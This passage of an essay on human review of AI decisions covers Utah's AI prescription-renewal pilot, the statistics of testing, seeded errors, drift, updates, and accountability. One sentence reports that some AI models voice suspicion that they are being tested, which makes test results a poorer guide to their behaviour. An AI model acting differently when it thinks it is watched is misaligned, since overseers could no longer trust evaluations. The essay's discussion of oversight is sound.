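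A standard for the pair can let a poor machine pass if the checker is good. If doctors caught half of the machine's 1,500 errors during a trial, 750 would remain, compared with the 1,200 that doctors make by themselves. But catch rates can fall as doctors get used to the machine, and the hospital could then be worse off than before it bought it. The machine should therefore also meet a minimum standard alone: even when nobody checks its work properly, patients should be no worse off than they would be without it. This should hold for the most serious errors and for each group of patients, not just on average.

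## What evidence would show that an AI meets the standard?

Suppose a hospital will let an AI system renew prescriptions if it gets fewer than one decision in a thousand wrong. The natural way to test whether a particular system meets that limit is to let it work under supervision and count its mistakes. Even if it makes none, how much that proves depends on how many cases it handled.

### What a perfect record proves

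If an AI gets each case wrong with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting n cases in a row right is (1 − p)ⁿ. An AI with a 1% error rate would get 250 cases in a row right about 8% of the time. At a 1.2% error rate the chance is about 5%, and at higher rates it is lower. Statisticians therefore treat 1.2% as the 95% upper limit on the error rate after 250 cases without a mistake.

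For other numbers of cases, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives, when p is small,

upper limit ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that a machine errs in less than 0.1% of cases, the hospital needs about 3,000 cases without a mistake, and more if it finds any.

| Errors found | 95% upper limit after 250 cases | Cases needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
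|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 1.9% | 4,700 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 6,300 |

The hospital also has to set the number of test cases in advance and count every attempt. A machine with a 1% error rate has only an 8% chance of getting through 250 cases without an error, but if its maker can try five times and report the best result, the chance is 34%.

Such a test may miss dangerous errors because few of the cases are dangerous. If 5% of requests are unsafe, 250 requests will include about 12 unsafe ones. A machine that stops all 12 could still miss up to 22% of unsafe requests in general. The hospital can learn more by collecting unsafe requests from old records. If the machine stops 300 of those without a miss, the upper limit falls to 1%. But old records include only the dangers that somebody recognised, and the machine may do worse on the others.

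Relying on any of these figures means assuming that the test cases resemble the ones the AI will meet later, and that it behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. Some recent AI models produce statements that they suspect they are in a test, which makes it harder to predict their behavior in ordinary use from the results.

### Failures too rare to find by testing

By the rule of three, showing that software meets the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would take three billion hours without such a failure. One aircraft flying around the clock would need about 340,000 years, and 10,000 aircraft would need 34 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical amount of testing can show that software is this reliable.

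Multiplying two systems' failure rates shows how often both will fail together only if their failures are independent. Suppose two teams write separate programs for the same job, and tests show that each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both programs will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and confirming that they don't would take about as much testing as the multiplication was meant to save. A hospital has the same problem if it multiplies a machine's miss rate by a doctor's to estimate how often both will miss the same case.

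In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were safe. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that their rate was no higher, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to do that. Showing that they were 20% safer than people would take about 11 billion miles, because the difference in death rates would be so small.

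Driverless cars now cover such distances much faster. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 127 million miles by September 2025, with about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same areas. This is good evidence about serious injuries, which are common enough to compare, but much weaker evidence about deaths, since human drivers would have caused only one or two over that distance. Waymo has driven much further since then, but even over 500 million miles, human drivers would cause only about five deaths. The results also come only from the cities and roads that Waymo chose to serve.

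For the rarest and worst failures, a hospital therefore needs evidence besides a test record. It can get some by limiting what the AI can do. If ordinary software blocks every renewal of a drug that can be fatal in combination with another, an engineer can inspect the block without waiting for 3,000 patients to ask for the drug.

### Testing the person as well

Testing the machine alone doesn't show whether the doctor checking its decisions catches its errors. Suppose the hospital audits 500 of the decisions in the running example. Specialists with full medical records work out the right answer to each and find 20 machine errors. The doctor had corrected ten of those, so her catch rate was 50%. But with so few errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 73%.

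Suppose she had also wrongly changed five of the machine's 480 correct decisions. Then 10 of her 15 overrides were right, more than the half she needs to reduce errors. But a reviewer whose overrides were no better than coin tosses would do at least that well about 15% of the time. So even after the specialists' work, the hospital can't be confident that her review improves the decisions.

An audit needs to include about 100 machine errors to measure the human reviewer's catch rate, the share of those errors she catches, to within ten percentage points. If the machine errs in about 4% of cases, the audit has to cover roughly 2,400 decisions. If it errs in only 1%, the audit has to cover about 9,600, because a more accurate machine makes fewer errors to test the reviewer on.

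False overrides are easier to count than missed errors, because the hospital records each override and can examine them all. The missed errors are scattered among the thousands of decisions that the reviewer left alone.

A hospital can avoid much of this work by seeding errors, or mixing known wrong decisions into the ones the doctor reviews. Airport security does something similar. Software occasionally inserts the image of a gun or knife into the X-ray of a real bag, then shows the screener whether she spotted it. With 100 seeded errors, a hospital could measure the doctor's catch rate to within about ten percentage points without auditing anything else.

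Programmers have also used seeded faults to estimate how many real ones remain. If the doctor catches 180 real errors and 50 of 100 seeded ones, there were probably about 360 real errors, and she missed about 180 of them. This works only if the seeded errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, and made-up errors are unlikely to be. A tenfold overdose, for example, is easy to invent and fairly easy to notice, but a conversation in which the chatbot didn't ask about a new medicine is much harder to imitate. The best seeded errors are probably real ones from earlier audits, with the patients' details changed.

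Seeding also makes errors more common, and people are better at finding things that turn up often. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in images like those from a luggage scanner. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Adding 100 errors to the running example raises the total in 10,000 decisions only from 400 to 500. If the machine made ten errors, the same 100 would raise the total from 10 to 110, and the doctor would probably catch a larger share of errors in the test than she usually does. The hospital could keep seeding errors to keep her alert, but then most of the errors she caught would be fake.

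There is a practical danger too. If the doctor approves a seeded error, something else has to stop it before it reaches a pharmacy.

### Removing review in stages: Utah

Most organisations keep their arrangements for testing an AI private, but Utah has published much about its trial of AI prescription renewals. The state waived some of its rules for the company Doctronic under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which officials and the company signed in October 2025. The agreement excludes controlled substances, new prescriptions and changes of dose, and removes doctors' review in three phases.

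| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the first 250 | every renewal decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | the next 1,000 | every renewal decision, afterwards |
| 3 | everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Accounts of the first phase differ. In January, Fortune (2026) described it as the first 250 renewals in each category of medication. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot was originally to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but the state changed the terms to require 250 for each group of medications before that group advances. The office must also approve the move to the second phase.

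This change makes the test considerably better. The approved list has about 190 drugs, so 250 patients would have averaged little more than one per drug, and some drugs might never have come up. If the AI made no errors on 250 prescriptions in each group, the upper limit on the error rate for every group would be 1.2%, though one troublesome drug could still go unnoticed in a group of safe ones.

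Under the original plan, 250 cases without an error would have been enough for renewals to go out before a doctor saw them. Another 1,000 flawless cases would lower the upper limit on the error rate from 1.2% to 0.24%. The company's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients might use the system in its first year. In 20,000 renewals, an error rate of 1.2% would mean 240 wrong decisions, and 0.24% would mean 48.

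The agreement lists several benchmarks, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but gives no figure the company must reach. The state did set figures for a second company, Legion Health. According to the office's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation*, doctors must agree with Legion's AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Luck could still help an AI pass the first test, since it can pass with four disagreements, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 3.6%.

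### The first results

In May 2026, Utah published figures for the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor, for instance when the patient needed new lab work. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information on the other 9%. They thought 69% of the escalations were appropriate and 31% were overly cautious.

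Out of every 1,000 requests, 720 led to recommended renewals and 280 to escalations. Doctors questioned about 65 of the renewals and considered about 87 of the escalations unnecessary. The office said it welcomed overcaution in a new system and wasn't rushing to reduce it.

The state also gives a figure of 97%, which Fierce Healthcare explains is the share of recommended renewals that at least one of two doctors thought appropriate. The second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. So neither doctor would have approved about 22 of the 65 questioned renewals on the information available.

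The 91% figure better measures how often a doctor agrees with the AI. The second doctors saw only the disputed cases, so their reviews could only raise the agreement rate. If every doctor questioned 9% of renewals at random, the first or second doctor would still support 99% of renewals. Neither of Utah's figures would meet the 98% threshold for Legion, assuming the state counts agreement the same way for both companies.

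The office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, adds that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. In the disputed cases that Doctronic reported, it rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers found weaknesses when they tried to trick the system, but the office thought these were unlikely to harm ordinary users. The lack of serious incidents is reassuring about the service as it ran then, with a doctor authorising every renewal, but it is little evidence of what would have happened without the doctors.

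### What agreement with the company's doctors can show

Utah officials told the medical board in their *Healthcare AI* slides that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This suggests that the AI decides much as these doctors do, but it doesn't show how often any of them are right.

A high rate of agreement with doctors is strong evidence of safety only if the doctors are reliable. In the running example, the doctor and the machine disagree on 1,504 of 10,000 requests if their errors are independent. They agree only 85% of the time, although the machine is right 96% of the time. A machine that copied all the doctor's decisions would always agree with her but, like her, would be wrong in 12% of cases.

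The reviewers in Utah were Doctronic's own doctors, and Doctronic needs a good agreement rate to move to the next phase. Even if they judged every case honestly, they were checking recommendations the AI had already made, which is when automation bias occurs. A tired or hurried reviewer who deferred to the AI would have raised the agreement rate.

The reviewing doctors also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. A May memo by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) lists what may be missing. The AI checks a national database of prescriptions filled by pharmacies, whereas a full health record may contain recent blood tests, blood pressure readings, a new diagnosis of kidney disease, a pregnancy or a hospital letter stopping the drug. If the patient doesn't mention such a fact, neither the AI nor the reviewing doctor learns of it. They then agree on the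 renewal, and the statistics count their shared mistake as a success.

The memo's response is that ordinary renewals are often based on no more information than this. A doctor covering for a colleague may work through a queue of requests without looking closely at each patient's recent tests, and pharmacists in most states can give an emergency refill based on past prescriptions alone. This is a fair point about the standard, since the pilot shouldn't have to beat care that few patients receive. But the memo also acknowledges that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot's patients have. It recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full records or have a free video appointment, without requiring either. A requirement could exclude people with no regular doctor, about 22% of Utah's adults by one estimate.

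The memo also says that the formulary excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but it proposes blood tests for patients taking several drugs on the list, including the blood thinner apixaban and the diuretic chlorthalidone. At least for these drugs, a doctor who sees only the AI's summary lacks information that the state considers necessary.

Better evidence would come from doctors who don't work for the company, have the patient's full record and decide before they see the AI's answer. In March 2026, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, from Stanford Law School, criticised the pilot for having no plans for an independent evaluation. The state has since begun one.

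Even independent doctors can only judge whether a renewal looks right. To learn whether patients do better, the state would have to follow them, preferably in a randomised trial like the Swedish one that counted cancers appearing after a normal mammogram. Researchers could assign patients to the AI or the usual route, then compare hospital admissions, side effects and gaps in treatment. Random assignment would also prevent bias from patients choosing Doctronic themselves, since those who do may be healthier, or less well looked after, than those who don't. In its memo, the office gives this unknown difference as one reason nobody can yet be confident about the system's safety.

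### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board found out about the pilot only after it had begun. In a letter dated 20 April 2026 and signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). It argued that every refill requires a doctor to reassess the patient, and that without this people may stay on an outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians similarly objected to any system that approves renewals without a doctor's review at the time.

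The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every refill, that medical experts had examined the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. The state invited the board to review the results.

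This was a good answer about the first phase, but it didn't address the board's main objection, which applies to the later phases, when a prescription can reach the patient before any doctor has looked at it. The two sides could settle part of the disagreement by having doctors with full records reassess a random few hundred of the renewals the AI had approved, to find out how often a reassessment changes anything.

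The objection seems to have had some effect. The board and the office now have a joint working group, and the state has removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from Doctronic's list. The pilot was still in its first phase in August, according to Fierce Healthcare. The agreement's first term ran until October 2026, and any extension needed a new decision by the state. By 9 October the experiment had grown to include the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*. Nolla's system goes beyond renewals and may diagnose and treat mild acne.

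### When conditions change

An AI system that passes a test can still fail later or in another place. Many American hospitals used a program from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the program on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. They found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported, and the program missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

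Conditions can also change in a hospital where the machine used to work well, which engineers call drift. Prescription renewals could drift if a new drug interacts with old ones, or if the service becomes popular with older patients who take more medicines. A chatbot's first users may be better at answering its questions than later users. Even a few years' difference between the test images and the current patients can matter, as the London mammography sites found when their AI flagged far too many women.

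Checking a small sample each month is a slow way to notice that an AI is getting worse. Suppose an AI handles 2,000 prescription renewals a month and doctors check 100 of them, the minimum in Utah's third phase. If the share of unsafe renewals rises from 0.1% to 1%, about 20 patients a month will receive an unsafe renewal. There is a 37% chance that the doctors' sample will include none of these renewals, and if it does include some, the doctors may not recognise them as unsafe.

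A hospital can get better evidence by checking more of the renewals for riskier drugs. It can also track figures that cover every patient, such as how often the AI escalates, how often pharmacists query a prescription, and how many patients go to hospital soon after a renewal. These figures don't measure errors directly, but a sudden change in one is a reason to check more cases.

### An update makes a new system

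The rule of three assumes that the machine stays the same throughout the test. If its maker changes it after 200 flawless cases, those cases are evidence about the old version, and the new version needs its own test. Driverless cars' mileage records have the same weakness, because the makers keep changing the software.

After doctors in Utah judged 31% of the escalations overly cautious, Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That may well be sensible, because some patients would get their medicine sooner. But a less cautious system is likely to let more unsafe requests through, and the 91% agreement rate came from the cautious version. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar, has warned of "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to an approved tool with less scrutiny than the tool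 first faced.

Retesting everything after every small change would be impractical. One alternative is to run the old and new versions on the same past cases and have doctors review only the decisions that differ. If an update changes 100 decisions in 5,000, the doctors review those 100, and the evidence on the other 4,900 still applies. This method works less well for a chatbot, because the past cases already contain answers to the old version's questions. If the new version no longer asks about supplements, replaying old conversations won't reveal the omission.

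The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI medical devices describe planned changes in advance, along with the tests each change must pass. A hospital could ask the same of its supplier. It should also insist on knowing whether the product uses another company's language model, because that model may change without the supplier planning it. After a change, the hospital also has to retest the person or monitor that checks the AI, because a checker that caught most of the old version's errors may catch far fewer of the new one's, as the simulated cars showed.

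### Deciding in advance when to bring review back

Utah's office says that companies move to lighter review "on evidence, not on schedule", and that missing a benchmark stops the advance. The office can also end an agreement at any time and for any reason. But the Doctronic agreement specifies no result that would automatically return the pilot to an earlier phase. Without such a rule, officials would have to decide whether to move it back while the company argued that the latest figures were temporary and patients were already relying on the service.

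A hospital can avoid some of this by writing down its conditions before it removes any review. For the running example, doctors might go back to approving every renewal if

- a monthly audit of 500 random decisions finds 33 or more errors,
- a renewal probably caused a death or an emergency admission,
- an update changes the model or the questions it asks, or
- the supplier fails to deliver its monthly data.

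The figure of 33 comes from the machine's 4% error rate. At that rate, a monthly audit of 500 decisions should find about 20 errors, and by chance it would find 33 or more in fewer than one month in a hundred. If the error rate doubled to 8%, the audit would have about a 90% chance of finding at least 33 errors each month. If the rate rose to 5%, it would find that many in only about one month in fifteen. A hospital that wants to catch small changes has to audit more cases or combine results from several months.

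The conditions can be narrower than a return to full review. For apixaban and two similar drugs, Utah's memo proposes that a request go to a doctor if there is any sign of bleeding, that the first renewal last only 30 days, and that the patient see a doctor after about three months. A hospital could similarly restore review for one group of drugs or patients while the rest of the service continues.

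Someone also has to be available to do the reviewing. At five minutes each, 10,000 renewals take about 830 hours, or roughly five months' work for one full-time doctor. If the hospital has given its reviewers other jobs, it can't bring them back immediately, and those who return may be out of practice. The written conditions should specify who will review the renewals, how many they can handle in a day, and which patients can safely have a few days' supply while they wait.

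## What is a human backstop for, apart from accuracy?

Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a machine makes 400 errors in 10,000 renewal requests and a doctor's review raises that number to 488. If all errors are equally bad, the hospital can't justify her review on grounds of accuracy. The other benefits of having her review every request would have to outweigh the 88 extra errors.

Someone should answer for a decision that harms a patient, and people deserve a hearing and an explanation when a decision goes against them. Some choices depend on values rather than predictions, and many people believe that humans should keep power over other humans. These can be good reasons to involve a person in some cases, but not necessarily in every case.

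### Someone to answer for the decision

A patient who ends up in hospital after a wrong prescription renewal may want an explanation, an apology, compensation and some assurance that it won't happen to anyone else. A doctor can explain and apologise and, unlike a program, has a licence she can lose if she was careless. Pope Leo XIV made a related point to AI scientists at the Vatican on 30 October 2026. He warned that giving AI systems legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave victims "to confront a faceless entity", according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*.

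A doctor who signs a prescription renewal deserves blame for it only if she could have known it was wrong and could have stopped it. If the chatbot never asked about a new medicine and she had thirty seconds to read its summary, she could do neither. The company that built the chatbot and the hospital that bought it had far more influence over the result. They can also explain what happened, pay compensation and change the service. The need for someone to answer for mistakes is therefore a strong reason to hold people responsible for the machine, but a weaker reason to have a doctor approve each decision.

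### A hearing and an explanation

When Catherine Taylor of Arkansas applied for federal housing assistance, an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into the result. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) uses this story, told by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, to examine whether people have a right to a human decision, a version of which already exists in European data protection law. Huq argues that people choose every system's goals and data, so the right means something distinct only if a person, acting as a backstop, exercises judgment after the machine has classified someone.

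One argument for a right to a hearing is that people know things about themselves that a database doesn't contain. Another is that a hearing matters even when it doesn't change the decision. The legal theorist T.R.S. Allan holds that letting people take part in a decision treats them as morally responsible equals, and that the law's claim on citizens' allegiance depends on this. There is also some evidence that people comply more readily with officials who have listened to them, although some researchers have challenged it.

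Huq rejects all of these as a general basis for the right. He argues that officials who review refusals will hear from undeserving applicants, whom he calls Elizabeth Taylors, as well as from wrongly refused Catherines. Officials can't reliably tell the two apart, and wealth and education may influence who appeals. Approving an Elizabeth also does harm, because her benefit could have gone to someone in need. In the earlier example, the doctor who reviewed only the machine's flags cleared 200 safe requests but also 30 unsafe ones. If the database is wrong or lacks an important fact, Huq would rather correct it for everyone than fix one case at a time.

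Huq also doubts that people always treat others with more dignity than machines do. An official in a busy welfare office may judge an applicant hastily, dislike her, or discuss her failings in front of others. The applicant might find an impersonal website less humiliating. Huq suggests that the wish for a human listener may be "little more than an aesthetic preference", which later generations might not share. However, he admits in a footnote that he may have no complete reply to Allan. He just isn't convinced that a legitimate state must involve each person in its decisions.

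Huq argues persuasively that a right of review won't reliably reduce errors. But Catherine Taylor needs somewhere to live now, and a better database next year won't help her much with that. Without a way to object, she depends on the organisation finding its own mistake. Her objection may also alert the organisation to the error in its database, and Huq accepts that individual reviews might help to diagnose faults in a system.

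He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human decision. At a minimum, the system would have to use sound data and meet the industry's usual performance standards, though he leaves much of the detail to later work. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) welcomes the idea and suggests that people may one day demand that governments use AI to make decisions. Working from international law, Shany (2023) compares the case for a right to a human decision with the moral claims, analysis of problems and political support that helped earlier human rights gain recognition.

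An explanation is easier to automate than a hearing. *Reason giving without reasoners* (AUSPUBLAW, 2025) describes Nevada's plan to use AI to draft rulings on disputed unemployment claims from hearing transcripts and other evidence. A human referee would sign or revise each draft, and the state hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. The claimant would still receive written reasons signed by a referee, but nobody can study a long transcript in five minutes. The reasons might be good even if no person had used them to decide the claim. The state would also investigate whenever a referee disagreed with a draft, which could improve the software but might make referees reluctant to disagree.

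Who gets to speak to a person is also a question of fairness. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for an arrangement in which elites keep access to human judgment while everyone else gets automated decisions. In one of her examples, social media companies moderate most posts in bulk but reserve human review for a select few. If people deserve a hearing, a hospital shouldn't offer one only to patients who know whom to call.

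### Choices about values

A machine may predict that a drug has a 2% chance of causing serious bleeding, but this doesn't settle whether a patient should take it. One patient might accept the risk because the drug lets her work, and another might not. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) argues that the case for letting machines take over because people decide badly neglects the emotional and moral considerations involved in deciding about human beings.

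Even Huq, who thinks machines should make some decisions, excludes those with an ethical component. He was writing in 2020 about systems that predict outcomes from past data, and he expected this limit to last for the foreseeable future. Today's language models can discuss moral reasons at length, so it is less clear that they lack the ability to make ethical judgments. But even a model that reasons well about punishment has no authority to decide how harshly a society should punish.

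The best reply is that people can settle many questions of value before any case arises. When a hospital decides that an unsafe renewal is ten times as bad as a needless delay, it makes a moral choice that the machine can apply to everyone. If each doctor makes that choice herself, a patient's treatment depends on who is on duty. Huq gives the example of the US federal sentencing guidelines, a simple set of rules that the Supreme Court made no longer binding on judges in 2005. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew as well.

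General rules can't cover a case that nobody foresaw, and they leave little room for mercy. Huq thinks mercy is a poor basis for a right because nobody is entitled to it. That is true of each individual, but removing everyone who could show mercy would still change a court. When a decision depends on a patient's own values, the important thing is to ask her, and a chatbot can do that if its designers included the question.

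### Power over people

Leo XIV told the scientists that some decisions must never be delegated. He also called for "effective, informed and responsible human oversight" whenever a decision affects someone's life or freedom or involves force. He worried that a person on a target list or in a border control database becomes a mere data point. His two demands are not quite the same, because a ban on delegation seems to require a person to make the decision, while oversight could mean monitoring a machine that makes it. But a reviewer who confirms everything would satisfy neither demand, since her oversight is not effective.

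Another argument is political and doesn't depend on religious belief. A government that wants to arrest or deport thousands of people needs many officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse, delay or tell a journalist. Software that does the same work removes those obstacles. Huq recognises part of this argument, that automation makes a power easier for a state to use, so the state may use it more. He says there might be an obligation to keep a person involved in the use of lethal drones if that limited their use without seriously harming a war effort. He also sees some value in officials having discretion, because it prevents lawmakers from fixing in advance exactly how every law will apply.

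But human officials have carried out many of history's worst abuses, so their presence guarantees little. Delay is also harmful when the state is paying benefits rather than making arrests. Huq doubts that scattered individuals could use a right to a human decision to correct their imbalance of power with the state, and prefers to break up or limit that power directly. Courts and legal limits don't depend on the conscience of whoever is on duty. They work slowly, though, and an official who refuses to act can prevent harm before a court hears about it. That possibility is a serious reason to keep people in decisions to jail or kill, but it has almost no bearing on renewing blood pressure tablets.

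### Meaningful human control

Philosophers have tried to define the kind of control that makes it reasonable to hold someone responsible for a machine. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant reasons people have for wanting it to act or not, and to the facts those reasons depend on.
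- **Tracing:** what the system does can be traced to at least one person, among those who designed or use it, who understands its abilities and effects and accepts that others may hold them responsible.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds to the tracing condition that this person could influence the system's behaviour.

The renewal machine meets the tracking condition if it stops a drug that endangers a pregnancy whenever the patient is pregnant. It fails if it has learned to approve whatever doctors usually approve, even when the patient is pregnant. The pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk failed this way because it responded to a pattern in old records rather than to the danger that concerned the doctors.

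Tracing can fail even when many people are involved. The developer may not understand the medicine, the medical director may not understand the model, and the reviewing doctor may see only a summary, so nobody knows enough to be properly responsible for the whole. The hospital could correct this by appointing a director who learns what the machine can't detect and has the power to suspend it.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision, so an unattended machine could satisfy both. A machine might also fail both even if a doctor clicks "approve" every time. The account is less helpful when people's reasons conflict, because somebody still has to decide whose reasons the machine should track. For example, a patient may want her medicine today, while her insurer wants a cheaper drug and her doctor wants a blood test first.

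### The person who takes the blame

A backstop who has little control over the system may simply be the easiest person to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines accidents in which people held someone responsible who had little control over an automated system. The title compares the nearest human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

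On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but had been looking at her phone.

Federal investigators found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. Its software kept reclassifying her and wasn't designed to expect pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, and had programmed that system to wait a second before braking hard, to avoid reacting to false alarms. It had also reduced the staff in each test car from two to one. The investigators named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as a contributing one. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber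 but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

Vasquez bore some of the blame, since the investigators thought an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But Uber had assigned her alone to watch a machine that rarely needed her, a task people are known to do badly. Uber reached a settlement with Herzberg's family and later sold its self-driving division, but only Vasquez faced criminal charges. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) counts the crash as a moral crumple zone, and notes that an operator can serve as one whether or not she could have helped prevent the failure.

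Medicine could go the same way. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) cites a warning that both clinicians and patients may become scapegoats when an opaque system fails. A hospital might blame the doctor for signing a bad renewal, or the patient for not mentioning a supplement that the chatbot never asked about. If that satisfies everyone, the hospital has less reason to repair the chatbot, so a backstop can reduce accountability as well as provide it.

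### Measuring how much the person contributes

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, distinguish a person's assigned duties from her causal responsibility, meaning how much she actually contributes to the outcome. They measure the second using entropy, written H, which is a measure of uncertainty. Entropy is zero if the result is certain and one bit for a fair coin toss. For a machine that sorts cases and a person who has the final word, the measure is

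responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Y is the machine's answer and Z is the final decision. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the final decision before the machine's answer is known, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. If a doctor always confirms the machine's answer, that answer reveals the final decision and her responsibility is zero. If she ignores the machine and her decisions are unrelated to its answers, her responsibility is 100%.

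The next table applies the formula to a doctor who errs in 12% of cases when working alone. It assumes that half the requests are unsafe, that both kinds of error are equally common and equally bad, and that her evidence is independent of the machine's. It also assumes that she knows exactly how reliable she and the machine are, and overrules the machine only when it is more likely than not to be wrong.

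| Machine error rate | Decisions she overturns | Her responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 9.4% | 45% |
| 4% | 2.3% | 16% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 3% |

The doctor is equally skilled in every row. As the machine improves, her evidence is less often strong enough to outweigh its answer, so if she is sensible, she intervenes less and her share of the outcome shrinks.

Douer and Meyer prove that the same thing happens throughout their model. They measure ability by detection sensitivity, the number of standard deviations between the typical evidence for one kind of case and the typical evidence for the other. In their main example, a weapon system that needs a person's approval, the operator's responsibility falls below 20% when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as she is, and is close to zero when it is more than three times as sensitive. These ratios compare sensitivities, not error rates.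 Under the table's assumptions, a machine that errs in 4% of cases is only about one and a half times as sensitive as a doctor who errs in 12%.

An operator can keep more influence if she weighs errors very differently than the machine's designers do. When the machine was three times as sensitive as the operator, such a large difference raised her responsibility from under 10% to between 40% and 50%. This gives some support to keeping people for their values, but only if the organisation wants the operator's values to prevail over the designers'.

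The measure counts a doctor's influence on decisions, whether or not that influence does any good. A doctor who decided every case by tossing a coin would score 100%, so a hospital that tried to raise its doctors' scores could encourage bad overrides. The measure also leaves out the influence of the people who built the machine or set its threshold.

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model in two laboratory experiments. Its predictions correlated strongly with participants' actual influence and with their own sense of it. The exception was participants who were poor at the task but had a much better system to help them. They relied on the system too little and so took on more responsibility than they should have.

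### Who feels responsible for a crash?

An organisation might hope that a backstop who feels responsible will take more care. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how an AI's help affects that feeling. They asked 274 people to monitor a simulated delivery drone in ten short videos. Each time the drone met a problem such as bad weather, participants had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. An AI greyed out actions it classified as unsafe, leaving some participants with all six and others with four, two or one.

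In the first nine videos, the AI left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that every participant would experience one. They then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

People with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and those three groups didn't differ significantly from one another. The one-action group also felt they had done less to cause the crash and understood less about it. They had made the best decisions in the first nine videos, because the AI left them only the correct action. Offering four or two actions instead of six did not significantly improve accuracy. The AI's help therefore made the drone safer only when it left people no choice, which was also when they felt less responsible.

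Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, provided a meaningful choice remains. In their experiment, participants supervised simulated drones and could not have prevented the final crash. Those with several options felt more responsible for it only because they seemed to have a choice. An employer could produce the same feeling with controls that do nothing, and the researchers warn against such "pseudo-choices". The participants weren't professional drone supervisors, and the experiment didn't test whether feeling responsible makes people more careful. But it does suggest that a doctor's sense of responsibility is poor evidence that she has any control.

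### Which aims need a person in every decision?

A hospital can provide accountability and compensation without having a doctor sign every renewal. Accountability requires a named official who understands the machine, can suspend it and has to explain its failures. Liability rules can ensure that injured patients are compensated without having to prove that a particular doctor was careless. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that an official who sees only overall results may learn of individual harm late. She therefore also needs complaints, reports of injuries and a record of what the machine did.

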